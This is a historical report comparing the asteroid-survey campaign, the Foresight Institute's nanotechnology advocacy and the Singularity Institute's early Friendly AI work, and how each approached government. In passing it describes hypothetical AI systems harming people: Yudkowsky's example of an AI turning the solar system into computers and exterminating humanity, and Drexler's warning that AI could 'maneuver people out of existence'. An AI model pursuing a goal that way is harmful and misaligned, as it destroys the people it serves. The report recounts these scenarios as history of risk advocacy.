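# Nanotechnology and Asteroid-Impact Campaigns as Models for Early AI Risk Advocates

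## The three campaigns and what is being compared

In the 1980s and 1990s, two small groups tried to draw attention to catastrophes that had not yet happened. Astronomers warned that a large asteroid would eventually strike the Earth, and they wanted governments to pay for telescopes to find it first. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, warned that molecule-sized machines might one day copy themselves out of control, and it wanted the people who would build them to agree on safety rules in advance. In July 2000 a third group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), took up the danger of machines more intelligent than humans. This report asks how much SIAI's founders borrowed from the two earlier campaigns, and why the astronomers reached government sooner. The answers depend on how "borrowed" and "reached government" are defined.

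### The three groups

The asteroid campaigners were mostly working scientists at universities, observatories and NASA. They had no founding charter, and the nearest thing to a membership list is the roster of a workshop that NASA organized in 1991, with 24 people from four continents. They were concerned with near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. According to NASA's *Introduction* to the workshop's report, the greatest danger comes from objects more than 1 kilometer across, which strike once to several times in a million years and do damage over the whole planet. *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992), the report that Congress had requested, argued that any defense had to begin with a comprehensive search. Near-Earth objects pass near Earth every few years on orbits that astronomers can calculate far ahead, so a patient search with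 ground-based telescopes would find nearly all the large ones, usually decades before any impact. Comets on long orbits are the exception and might give as little as two years' warning.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom with molecular machines, which is different from the materials science now called nanotechnology. Drexler expected the coming breakthroughs to seize public attention, and he wanted sound ideas in circulation beforehand. The Foresight Institute began in 1986 as a response to the book, according to its press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Its members feared accidents with self-replicating machines and deliberate abuse, including secret development by undemocratic regimes. They also wanted the technology built, for medicine and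 for cheap, clean manufacturing. They appealed first to researchers and companies. In the *Foresight Guidelines* (2000), a set of voluntary safety rules, they asked developers to regulate themselves and, as a group, endorsed no treaty.

Drexler's proposal centered on the assembler, a hypothetical machine that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exactly the right position to bond. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reproduce a description of one in their review *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A box supports a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions, and conveyors bring molecules to power the motors and to serve as building material. The arm adds this material to the workpiece one or a few atoms at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build a copy of itself. If every machine makes one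 copy in each round, a single machine becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds. In the "gray goo" scenario, such machines escape control and consume the biosphere. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," Drexler wrote, in a passage that the Foresight Institute keeps on its website.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000. Its tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013. The founders feared that an AI able to improve its own design would quickly go far beyond the human level, and that humanity's future would then depend on what it chose to do. They addressed the people who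 might write such software and the donors who might fund the institute's own attempt. They did not seek help from Congress. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign beside selective support. Relinquishment was computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity decline to develop certain technologies, while selective support meant speeding up whichever technology looked safest. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable, and called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error.

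Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the point at which it can make plans in the real world up to any higher level of ability. The term describes the system's behavior and leaves its internal workings open. Yudkowsky ruled out designs that work only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false, since a machine that kept improving would outgrow them. He also considered a story a skeptic might tell, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to solve it and exterminates humanity in the process, although nobody in the story wishes anyone harm. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears the story, including the skeptic, immediately knows that the outcome is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood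 that judgment might avoid such an outcome. He did not claim that anyone yet knew how to build such an AI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) uses a similar test for AI, counting risks whose moral significance is comparable to extinction or greater. Gray goo and a hostile superintelligence clearly meet the definition. Asteroids fit it less clearly because the astronomers set their threshold at worldwide damage, which is less severe than extinction. Still, much of the scientific interest in impacts dates from 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez and others proposed that one had ended the age of the dinosaurs.

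| Group | Beginning | Principal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid astronomers | No founding date; Alvarez's impact hypothesis (1980) and a NASA workshop at Snowmass, Colorado (July 1981) are the usual starting points | *The Spaceguard Survey* (January 25, 1992) |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | *Engines of Creation* (1986); *Foresight Guidelines* (first public version June 14, 2000) |
| Singularity Institute | July 27, 2000 | *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (June 14, 2001); *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 15, 2001) |

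### What would make one campaign a template for another

Someone who calls the asteroid or the nanotechnology campaign a "template" for AI advocacy may mean that the AI advocates deliberately copied it. This is the strongest claim, and it needs a document from the time in which they name the earlier campaign as their model. Failing that, it needs close agreement in wording or structure and some sign that the later authors had read the earlier text. This standard is reasonable because people do leave such documents. The drafters of the Foresight Institute's rules cited the guidelines on recombinant DNA, the basic technique of genetic engineering, that the US National Institutes of Health had issued almost 25 years before. The drafters took those guidelines as proof that a research community could prepare in advance and regulate itself. They also noted the limits of the comparison, writing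 that a molecular machine would differ from a living thing as a 747 differs from a sparrow. The astronomers borrowed less, writing in NASA's *Overview* of the proposed survey that they had taken the name Spaceguard from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Deliberate rejection can be documented in the same way, by a text that considers an option and turns it down, as Yudkowsky did with relinquishment.

A weaker claim is that two campaigns look alike because the same circle of people produced both. The evidence for shared origins comes from attendance lists, letters, mailing-list archives and endorsements. Drexler, for example, signed a short endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* as chairman of the Foresight Institute. This shows contact and good will, but it does not establish that Yudkowsky modeled anything on Foresight. People who talk to each other for years can arrive at the same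 assumptions, such as a low opinion of regulation, without copying one another.

Sometimes, though, only later writers made the comparison. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, from the research group Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarizes a 2022 chapter in which Seth Baum and three co-authors compared AI with asteroids, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and global warming. From asteroids they drew the lesson that policymakers can learn to take a risk seriously even if it has a high "giggle factor", meaning that people are inclined to laugh at it. A lesson like this needs only a fair description of both cases and may well be sound, but it is not evidence of what anyone had in mind in 2000.

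Real cases are harder to classify. The Foresight Institute announced its Guidelines on June 14, 2000, and the Singularity Institute published its own Guidelines on June 14, 2001. The shared word and date may reflect imitation. But "guidelines" was also the ordinary word for rules of this kind, and the National Institutes of Health had already used it. The matching dates could be a coincidence. Establishing imitation would require a comparison of the two texts or a remark by someone who was there.

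### What would count as reaching government

A policy entrepreneur, in political science, is someone who invests time, money and reputation in getting a problem and a proposed remedy onto the agenda of those who can act. John Kingdon popularized the term in 1984, and Mintrom (2019), in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, quotes his remark that such people "could be in or out of government". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, set out Kingdon's account of when they succeed. In that account, problems, remedies and politics move at different speeds. Attention shifts suddenly from one problem to the next, sometimes after a dramatic event. Remedies develop slowly, while specialists argue over whether they would work, what they would cost and whether elected officials would accept them. Politics, meaning the public mood, elections and the balance of power, determines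 whether anyone in office has a motive to act. Major change comes when all three line up, usually for a short time, so the entrepreneur has to have the remedy ready beforehand and wait for a problem to attach it to. The framework is loose, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that scholars who use it share its terms but not their definitions. It is more useful as a list of things to look for in the asteroid case than as a theory that the case could confirm.

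"Reaching government" can mean very different things. The weakest form is a hearing, where legislators listen to an invited witness and have no obligation to act afterwards. A request for a study is a slightly larger commitment, because an agency must then work on the problem and report back. In September 1990, for example, the US House of Representatives directed NASA to hold one workshop on finding asteroids faster and another on deflecting or destroying them, but the request did not fund any telescopes.

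A funded program pays for the remedy, such as telescopes, and the evidence for it is a budget line or a record of spending. A binding rule is a legal obligation, and it matters a good deal here who bears it. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) describes a congressional mandate for NASA to detect 90 percent of near-Earth objects 1 kilometer or more in diameter by 2008. A rule like that binds a public agency to do more of what its scientists already wanted. The Foresight Institute's drafters imagined a much heavier burden on private developers in the distant future of nanotechnology, with a legally enforceable framework of laboratory certification, unannounced inspections and stiff penalties. It would be a mistake to call both of these "regulation" and ask which campaign achieved it first. The four outcomes are also not successive stages, since a legislature can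 order a program without funding it, or fund one without making it compulsory.

Which campaign was faster therefore depends as much on the starting date as on the outcome chosen. For the astronomers, the House's request of 1990 came 49 years after Fletcher Watson, an astronomer, published an estimate of the impact rate based on the first three Earth-approaching asteroids. It came ten years after Alvarez's hypothesis, and less than a year after the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, brought its own recommendations to the House science committee in 1990, following an asteroid's close pass by the Earth the year before. If the outcome is instead the Spaceguard goal, NASA's 1998 commitment to find 90 percent of the large objects within ten years, each interval is about eight years longer.

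The start dates for the other two campaigns are no easier to choose. Foresight's could be the late 1970s, when Drexler began his analysis, or 1986. The AI campaign's could be 2000, or 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Whichever date is chosen, the Singularity Institute cannot fairly be called slow to reach government, because in 2001 it thought regulation was a bad idea and had decided not to seek any.

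## 1980–1992: Astronomers get Congress to ask for a survey plan

### The dinosaurs, Snowmass and the first searches

Watson's estimate of 1941 was roughly right, but hardly anyone acted on it for almost forty years. In the late 1960s, a class of engineering students at MIT worked out what to do if an asteroid named Icarus were heading for the Earth. Chapman (1998) writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that the study "led nowhere". Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist in Tucson, Arizona, took part in most of the events he describes, so his history is the fullest account but also a partisan one. He credits much of the change to space exploration. Spacecraft photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and the Apollo astronauts brought back rocks that let geologists date the Moon's craters and so calculate how often objects hit the Earth and Moon. Meanwhile, Eugene Shoemaker of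 the US Geological Survey settled a long argument by showing that an impact had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona.

In 1980, Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues published a paper in *Science* arguing that an asteroid about six miles across hit the Earth 65 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs. They based this on a layer of rock at Gubbio, Italy, that was rich in iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. Before then, crater counts had given only a rate of impacts. The people who later lobbied Congress used the paper's example of a specific catastrophe with victims everyone had heard of.

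Chapman found no evidence that the paper also prompted the government to act. In June 1980 NASA's outside advisers held a retreat on Martha's Vineyard to look for themes for the agency's future. A panel that included Barney Oliver, a vice-president of Hewlett-Packard, suggested the danger from asteroids and comets as one. That suggestion led to the Snowmass workshop of July 1981. A member of the Alvarez team attended, and by then the paper had given everyone present a reason to take the subject seriously, but the two lines of work seem to have started separately.

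Shoemaker chaired the workshop, which brought together astronomers, geologists, aerospace engineers and military experts. Chapman belonged to a small group that tried to describe the danger in a way that allowed comparison with floods and earthquakes. Others discussed how to find threatening objects and how to destroy them with nuclear explosives. George Wetherill of the Carnegie Institution worried that advocating nuclear weapons in space would unsettle the Cold War balance. The participants drafted 90 pages, which NASA planned to publish but never did. Some people later suspected that NASA had objected to the discussion of nuclear weapons. Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, several members and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much and never finished, which would mean that his workload delayed the campaign for a good part of the 1980s.

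Meanwhile, the searches continued on a very small scale. Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin, who later worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had started the first dedicated search in 1973 with an 18-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain in California. They photographed the same patch of sky twice and looked for anything that had moved. After they parted ways around 1982, Helin continued that program and Shoemaker began another on the same telescope with his wife, Carolyn. *The History of Spacewatch* (Brucker, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Tom Gehrels and Robert McMillan founded Spacewatch at the University of Arizona in 1980. Spacewatch replaced photographic plates with an electronic detector, the CCD, and used a computer to pick out the moving dots. *History and Current Programs*, a chapter of the 1992 survey report, puts the worldwide effort at fewer than a dozen full-time workers.

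The subject was also slow to gain respectability. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, an astronomer at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a talk on the present-day hazard for a conference on mass extinctions. The organizers rejected it, partly because they feared that talk of modern impacts would distort the discussion of ancient ones, but they allowed a poster after an appeal. Shoemaker had published his impact rates in 1983, but Chapman dates the first technical article on the hazard itself in a peer-reviewed journal to 1992, two years after the House made its request.

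### How the request got into the bill

On March 23, 1989, an asteroid then labeled 1989FC passed within 400,000 miles of the Earth, and nobody saw it until it had gone by. In a press release that made headlines around the world, NASA called this a near miss and said the asteroid would have hit the Earth had it come six hours earlier. Chapman calls this exaggerated and somewhat incorrect, because the asteroid's orbit does not exactly cross the Earth's, and many others pass closer without anyone noticing. The asteroid was at most half a mile across, smaller than the objects the astronomers would later make their priority.

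Three months later, on June 26, Morrison met about 25 congressional staffers at the invitation of the House's Space Caucus. One of them was Terry Dawson, who worked on the House science committee for George Brown, a Democratic representative who later chaired the committee for several years. Chapman thinks that *Cosmic Catastrophes*, the popular book he and Morrison published in 1989, was critical at this stage. In its last chapter, they finally told the public what the scientists at Snowmass had concluded.

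Engineers did the lobbying. In April 1990, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) issued a position paper, *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth*. It cited private communications from Shoemaker and Helin for some figures, and Morrison's House briefing for the statement that an individual's average risk from asteroids is comparable to that of an airplane trip. AIAA recommended an open, systematic search, using a few more telescopes at $2–3 million each, and a study of ways to deflect or destroy an asteroid. For the latter, it pointed to technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defense program often called Star Wars. With the Cold War ending, AIAA proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union lead the effort together.

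At Brown's request, Dawson then drafted language that closely followed the engineers' two recommendations, and it went into NASA's authorization bill, dated September 26, 1990. The committee conceded that the chance of a large impact was extremely small but called it "only prudent" to assess the threat, given the consequences. It wanted both workshops held within a year, preferably with other countries taking part, and expected the detection workshop to produce costs, a schedule and a list of equipment.

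Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, calls Brown the strongest supporter of the survey in Congress. Brown had a degree in physics and liked to describe himself as a scientist. Aware of how the subject sounded to his colleagues, he opened a 1993 hearing by granting that an asteroid had never killed any of their friends, relatives or constituents, but argued that oversight was most useful where it might push an administration to act.

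### The Spaceguard report

NASA did what the House had asked and little more. Jurgen Rahe, the NASA official in charge, appointed Morrison to run the detection workshop and John Rather, of NASA headquarters, to run the one on interception. Morrison's group met three times between June and November 1991. Eighteen of its 24 members worked in the United States, and the others came from Australia, Finland, France, India and the Soviet Union. Shoemaker, Helin, Gehrels and Chapman were members, as was Brian Marsden of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, where the Minor Planet Center kept track of asteroid orbits. A few members were outsiders, such as John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, but most studied asteroids for a living, and several would have been obvious candidates to run the survey they were designing. This is usual in astronomy, but it exposed them to the charge,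 which Chapman reports, that they were frightening the public to pay for their telescopes.

They built the plan around objects more than 1 kilometer across because of the dust a large impact would raise. Morrison explains in the report's summary that a large enough impact would throw so much dust into the stratosphere that temperatures would fall around the globe and harvests would fail. The group thought the smallest object that could do this was somewhere between 1 and 2 kilometers across. It also thought there were about two thousand objects larger than 1 kilometer near the Earth, and that astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of them.

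A telescope with a mirror two to three meters wide can detect a kilometer-wide asteroid 200 million kilometers away. The group proposed six telescopes with 2.5-meter mirrors, divided between the northern and southern hemispheres. They would scan 6,000 square degrees of sky every month with CCDs, and software would flag whatever moved against the stars, as Spacewatch had already shown was possible. A central office would compute the orbits, and existing radars would refine the important orbits. Discoveries would rise from a few a month to as many as a thousand a month. Nearly all of the additional objects would be small, since there are only a couple of thousand large ones to find. In the group's simulation, the survey found 91 percent of the large objects in 25 years, while a nearly complete census at the old pace would have taken several centuries.

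Morrison priced each telescope at $8 million, with $6 million for the instrument and its building and $1 million each for detectors and computing. Six telescopes and a $2 million central office came to about $50 million. The report's conclusions add $10–15 million a year for operations. Its budget chapter gives $8–10 million, which looks too low because the items listed there add up to $13–16 million. Over 25 years the whole survey would have cost roughly $300–425 million. NASA's proposed share was two telescopes, the central office and $5 million a year, and the agency would not have needed more than $8 million of new money in any year before 2001.

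### The arithmetic of the risk

In a draft chapter written with Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive danger, Morrison and Chapman worked out what an impact means for one person. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly by starvation. They estimate that an impact large enough to do this happens about once in 500,000 years. A person's risk of dying in one is the yearly chance of the impact multiplied by the share of people it kills:

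1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000 per year

Over a 70-year life, that risk comes to about 1 in 29,000. Including the risk from giant waves after somewhat smaller ocean impacts brings the rounded total to 1 in 20,000. If an impact kills 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. Chapman and Morrison published their comparison of impacts with other dangers in *Nature* early in 1994. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told newspaper readers that the chance of dying from an impact was the same as that of dying in an airplane crash, based on their comparison.

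The least certain number is the threshold size. Nobody knew how much dust the world's farms could withstand, or how well societies would cope with losing a year's food. If a 1-kilometer object were enough, the interval between such impacts would be closer to 100,000 years, and the lifetime risk would rise to about 1 in 6,000. Morrison and colleagues give a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 for that risk.

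The same calculation for other sizes supports concentrating on large objects. In 1908 an explosion over Tunguska, in Siberia, flattened hundreds of square miles of forest. Impacts of about that size come every few centuries and usually hit empty land or sea, so they cause only tens of deaths a year on average. An impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs might kill everybody, but it comes only once in 100 million years, so the average is about 50 deaths a year. The average yearly toll is highest for objects just large enough to ruin harvests, and the survey would have focused on those.

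Still, 3,000 deaths a year is only an average, and in nearly every year asteroids kill no one. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and popular writer, and Steven Ostro, who had been a member of Morrison's group, addressed this difficulty two years after the report, in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro 1994). They pointed out that smoking was then killing about 3 million people a year, so anyone who takes the averages seriously should spend the money on reducing smoking first. The obvious reply is that the end of civilization is a different kind of loss. Sagan and Ostro thought this reply fair, but said that anyone who makes it must also consider every other unlikely catastrophe of the same kind, including new pandemics and biological weapons. They asked what systematic effort anyone was making to show that asteroids were the worst of these.

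Such comparisons are still made and still need careful reading. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) finds that an asteroid larger than 140 meters is more likely to hit the Earth than an individual is to be struck by lightning. That is the chance of an impact anywhere on the planet, so it cannot be compared with the 1 in 20,000 figure, which is a person's chance of dying from one.

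### Why looking removes most of the risk

An asteroid's orbit is fixed for practical purposes, so over the next hundred years it will either hit the Earth or miss, and the odds of an impact reflect only what astronomers don't know. Each undiscovered asteroid carries a small share of the total risk, and that share drops to almost nothing once somebody finds it, calculates its path and sees that it will miss. If a survey finds 90 percent of the large asteroids and none is on a collision course, the remaining risk from large asteroids is a tenth of what it was, without anyone having to build a rocket.

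Comets on long orbits may visit the inner solar system only once in thousands of years, so the survey could not count them in advance. Morrison's group thought they might make up a quarter of the most energetic impacts. Removing 91 percent of the other three-quarters leaves about a third of the original risk. The group's own estimate was a little more favorable, a reduction of up to 75 percent over 25 years and about 50 percent after the first ten, because the telescopes would also give some warning of comets.

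The survey would protect people only if it found an object that threatened the Earth, and the group was fairly open about this. It put the chance of discovering a real threat within the next century or two at less than 1 percent. In that case, astronomers would have decades of warning, and governments would have to pay for a deflection costing far more than the telescopes. Otherwise, the survey would show that no deflection was needed. The astronomers could therefore ask for a modest sum at once and leave the question of funding a deflection until they found a threatening asteroid.

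### The quarrel over nuclear defenses

The interception workshop met at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico on January 14–16, 1992, days before the date on the survey report. According to NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop*, the participants considered how to track, inspect, land on, deflect or destroy an object. John Rather had invited many former colleagues from the nuclear weapons laboratories. Edward Teller, a principal inventor of the hydrogen bomb and a champion of missile defense, was the dominant figure.

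The meeting began with a dispute about how large an asteroid had to be to be dangerous. Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had argued that any asteroid more than 4 meters across would get through the atmosphere and explode, and that this happened about once a year and killed an average of hundreds of people annually. Morrison (2003) recalls that he and Shoemaker told the audience this was wrong, but that nobody asked a question and most of the weapons scientists then presented ways of shooting down 4-meter asteroids. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that such asteroids were about the size of a ballistic missile.

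The evidence strongly favored the astronomers. Rocky objects smaller than about 50 meters break up too high to do serious harm, and the AIAA had found no recorded case of an asteroid killing anyone. The mistake mattered because the size of the target determines the kind of defense. A 4-meter rock is visible only days before it arrives, so stopping it would require interceptors waiting on the launch pad. Defending against a kilometer-wide asteroid would require only a telescope and a few decades of notice.

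The laboratories had a better argument than Wood's, because nuclear explosives did seem to be the only tool for large objects. Ahrens and Harris (1992), in *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, calculated that a rocket could deflect a body of about 100 meters by hitting it, but they saw no practical alternative to nuclear explosions for anything much bigger. They also thought it safer to push an asteroid than to blow it apart, though its response to the push was uncertain because it depends on what the asteroid is made of and how firmly it holds together. Canavan, of Los Alamos, argued in *What Can We Do About It?* that detection and defense together justified spending $50–100 million a year, and that deflection experiments were feasible and necessary.

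Teller's after-dinner speech was mild, given his reputation. He wanted people to focus mainly on learning about asteroids, and then to practice on harmless ones, so that nobody would be trying a method for the first time in an emergency. At the same meeting, he also suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

Within a year or so he accepted that small objects were not the problem and that a ground-based survey made sense, but the disagreement over experiments remained. At a conference in Erice, Sicily, in the spring of 1993, Teller argued that countries would need a long time to agree on using nuclear devices in space and should begin. The astronomers answered that technology would improve in the meantime. Both sides signed a statement saying that "many of us" believed building and testing could wait until a specific threat appeared. Morrison notes that this group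 included nearly everyone except Teller.

By then the quarrel had done some damage. Rather's workshop had kept journalists out, and they concluded that weapons designers were looking for work after the Cold War. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman had his name taken off the workshop's report.

Sagan's more basic objection, beyond bad publicity, was that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could, with more effort but not vastly more, push one toward it. Sagan and Ostro calculated that, among the hundred or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would come close enough to be turned into a weapon. One candidate, 1991 OA, could be steered into the Earth in 2070 with explosions totaling about 60 megatons. Once a survey had cataloged nearly all two thousand large asteroids, someone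 with the right rockets and bombs might need only a few years to find a suitable one. The natural risk of a civilization-ending impact was one in a few thousand per century. They could not calculate the risk of misuse, but they thought it was probably much higher, and they did not trust treaties or shared control to contain it.

Sagan and Ostro still considered the survey a reasonable precaution, although Chapman remembers Sagan musing that it might be better not to look at all. They advised searching now and building no defense until a threatening asteroid turned up. With asteroids, little is lost by waiting, because the warning would probably run to decades. Waiting does not work for long-period comets, which might give a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged this, but judged that a defense against such comets was more than the world could afford and would bring dangers of its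 own.

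## 1986–1998: The Foresight Institute and the gray goo warning

Unlike Sagan and Ostro, Drexler could not count on decades of warning, because he thought the machines he envisioned might destroy the biosphere within days. His case was also harder to make than the astronomers', because they could point to craters, while nobody had built an assembler or knew how to build one.

### What Drexler proposed

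Drexler's argument in *Engines of Creation* starts from the living cell. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions in a strand of RNA. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins, and then to use protein machines to build tougher ones out of metal, ceramic or diamond. These second-generation machines would be the assemblers. He argued that they were feasible because natural molecular machines already perform the basic functions, and because engineers can combine parts that perform those functions into more complex machines. The second point is more a prediction than a fact, since a ribosome makes only proteins and, as Drexler acknowledged, no cell makes diamond fiber. He still expected the technology to spread around the world within ten to fifty years.

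Drexler argued that assemblers would be fast because they would be small. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could swing back and forth about fifty million times as quickly. For such an arm, a million movements a second would be slow, equivalent to a person moving an arm about once a minute. Some natural enzymes process almost a million molecules a second. Large products would need vast numbers of assemblers working together. In Drexler's best-known illustration, assemblers in a vat of milky fluid link up into the shape of a rocket engine and build it in less than a day, at a tenth of the usual weight.

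In a chapter called "Thinking Machines", Drexler applied similar reasoning to AI. He distinguished technical AI, which would design things, from social AI, which would deal with people. He thought technical AI would matter more because it would speed up work on assemblers. His example of technical AI was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford. Lenat and EURISKO won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets other players had laughed at. Drexler expected assemblers to build better computers in turn, and imagined a machine the size of a coffee mug that thought a million times faster than a brain and did a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

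Drexler wrote that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence," or could help build a better world, and might even help people control AI itself. He thought that only an immensely powerful world state could stop AI research everywhere, and that such a state would itself be terribly dangerous. He wanted people to start immediately on developing institutions to manage the technology. He published this fourteen years before the Singularity Institute was founded. Although AI arrived before assemblers, Drexler had been less sure of it, because he thought AI required new science and assemblers required only engineering.

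### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

Writers had worried about self-replicating machines since the 1910s, as Freitas and Merkle record in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler estimated that a replicator, meaning an assembler with everything it needs to copy itself, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be conservative. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

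If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours and a barely visible speck in a century. But the copies make copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds:

number of machines after t seconds = 2^(t/1,000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings and gives about 69 billion machines. If every atom is carbon, a billion atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

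| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 metric tons |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ kilograms, more than the Earth |

After ten hours, the 69 billion machines would weigh less than a grain of rice and be easy to overlook. Most of the growth comes at the very end, so a defense that started when the problem became obvious would have little time to work.

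A machine cannot outweigh the planet it feeds on, and Drexler noted that the replicators in his example would have used up their bottle of chemicals long before reaching that size. He feared a replicator that could feed on living things, and he described artificial bacteria that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

### What the sum leaves out

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, made what he called a first attempt to analyze this danger quantitatively. "Ecophagy", meaning eating the environment, was his more formal name for gray goo. Diamond-like machines need carbon, and ordinary rock contains only 320 parts per million of it. Living things are about 23 percent carbon by weight, which makes them by far the richest source. The shortage of carbon would therefore protect the Earth's crust, but not the people living on it. All the life on Earth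 contains roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, enough for replicators weighing about a five-billionth as much as the planet. At Drexler's rate, the machines would use it up after about 29 hours.

Energy also limits the machines to the surface. Natural radioactivity in rock gives off a tiny fraction of a watt per cubic meter, while the designs of the time needed at least 100,000. Living matter supplies fuel as well as carbon. It might not supply enough fuel to turn all its carbon into diamond, which stores more energy than flesh or wood, but Freitas noted that the leftover carbon could enter the air as carbon dioxide and still be lost to life. Shortages of other elements would slow copying further, and a shortage of sulfur, the scarcest relative to what the designs required, might make each round up to 41 times longer.

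Carried by a wind of 10 meters a second from a single starting point, the machines would also need about 23 days to reach the other side of the world. An attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places at once.

Waste heat is the most important limit. Rearranging atoms releases heat, which Freitas assumed to be about 100 million joules per kilogram processed. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would produce more warming and be detected sooner. Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to deploy defenses.

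This is reassuring only if the authorities are watching and have defenses ready, and Freitas called readiness to stop the machines the most important limit. His 20-month estimate also depends on the energy needs of designs that nobody had built. The analysis rebuts the two-day scenario but leaves the case for preparation largely intact. Freitas also thought that machines able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident, since building them would take long and deliberate effort. That makes malicious developers a greater concern than careless ones, and safety rules for honest developers help less against malice.

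### Building an institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson, his wife at the time, started the Foresight Institute the year *Engines* came out. It opened membership to anyone, published a newsletter and tried to build a community before a nanotechnology industry existed. Its supporters came disproportionately from computing. Drexler was a visiting scholar in Stanford's computer science department, and John Walker, a founder of the design-software company Autodesk, was among the Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who backed the work. Foresight remained small for a group that hoped to guide a whole technology. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later reviewed the field, put Foresight's 2013 revenue at about $814,000.

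In October 1989 the institute held its first nanotechnology conference, in Palo Alto. The conference became a regular series where working scientists presented papers, which gave Foresight a place in the research community that an organization that only issued warnings might not have had. Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote *Unbounding the Future* (1991) for the general public.

The institute also gave prizes, following the example of the physicist Richard Feynman. In a 1959 lecture on building things at the smallest scale, Feynman had offered $1,000 each for a tiny electric motor and a page of text shrunk 25,000 times. *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998) reports that Foresight gave annual awards of $5,000 in Feynman's name. In 1996 the institute announced a $250,000 grand prize for the first person to build both a nanoscale robotic arm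 and a computing device that showed a nanotechnology computer was feasible.

All of these prizes rewarded progress toward the technology. Drexler had told critics in 1990, "I have not advocated nanotechnology, I have advocated understanding it." That distinction is hard to maintain for an organization offering $250,000 to whoever builds the arm. But the prizes were consistent with Foresight's view that someone would develop the technology anyway.

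### Prepare early and do not ban

Drexler's reason for starting early came from the history of rocketry. The pioneers of spaceflight spent so much time insisting that rockets would work in a vacuum that they had little left to discuss what rockets were for. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States had no considered strategy and chose a race to the Moon, which Drexler called a hollow stunt. He wanted the debate over assemblers to happen before a comparable breakthrough.

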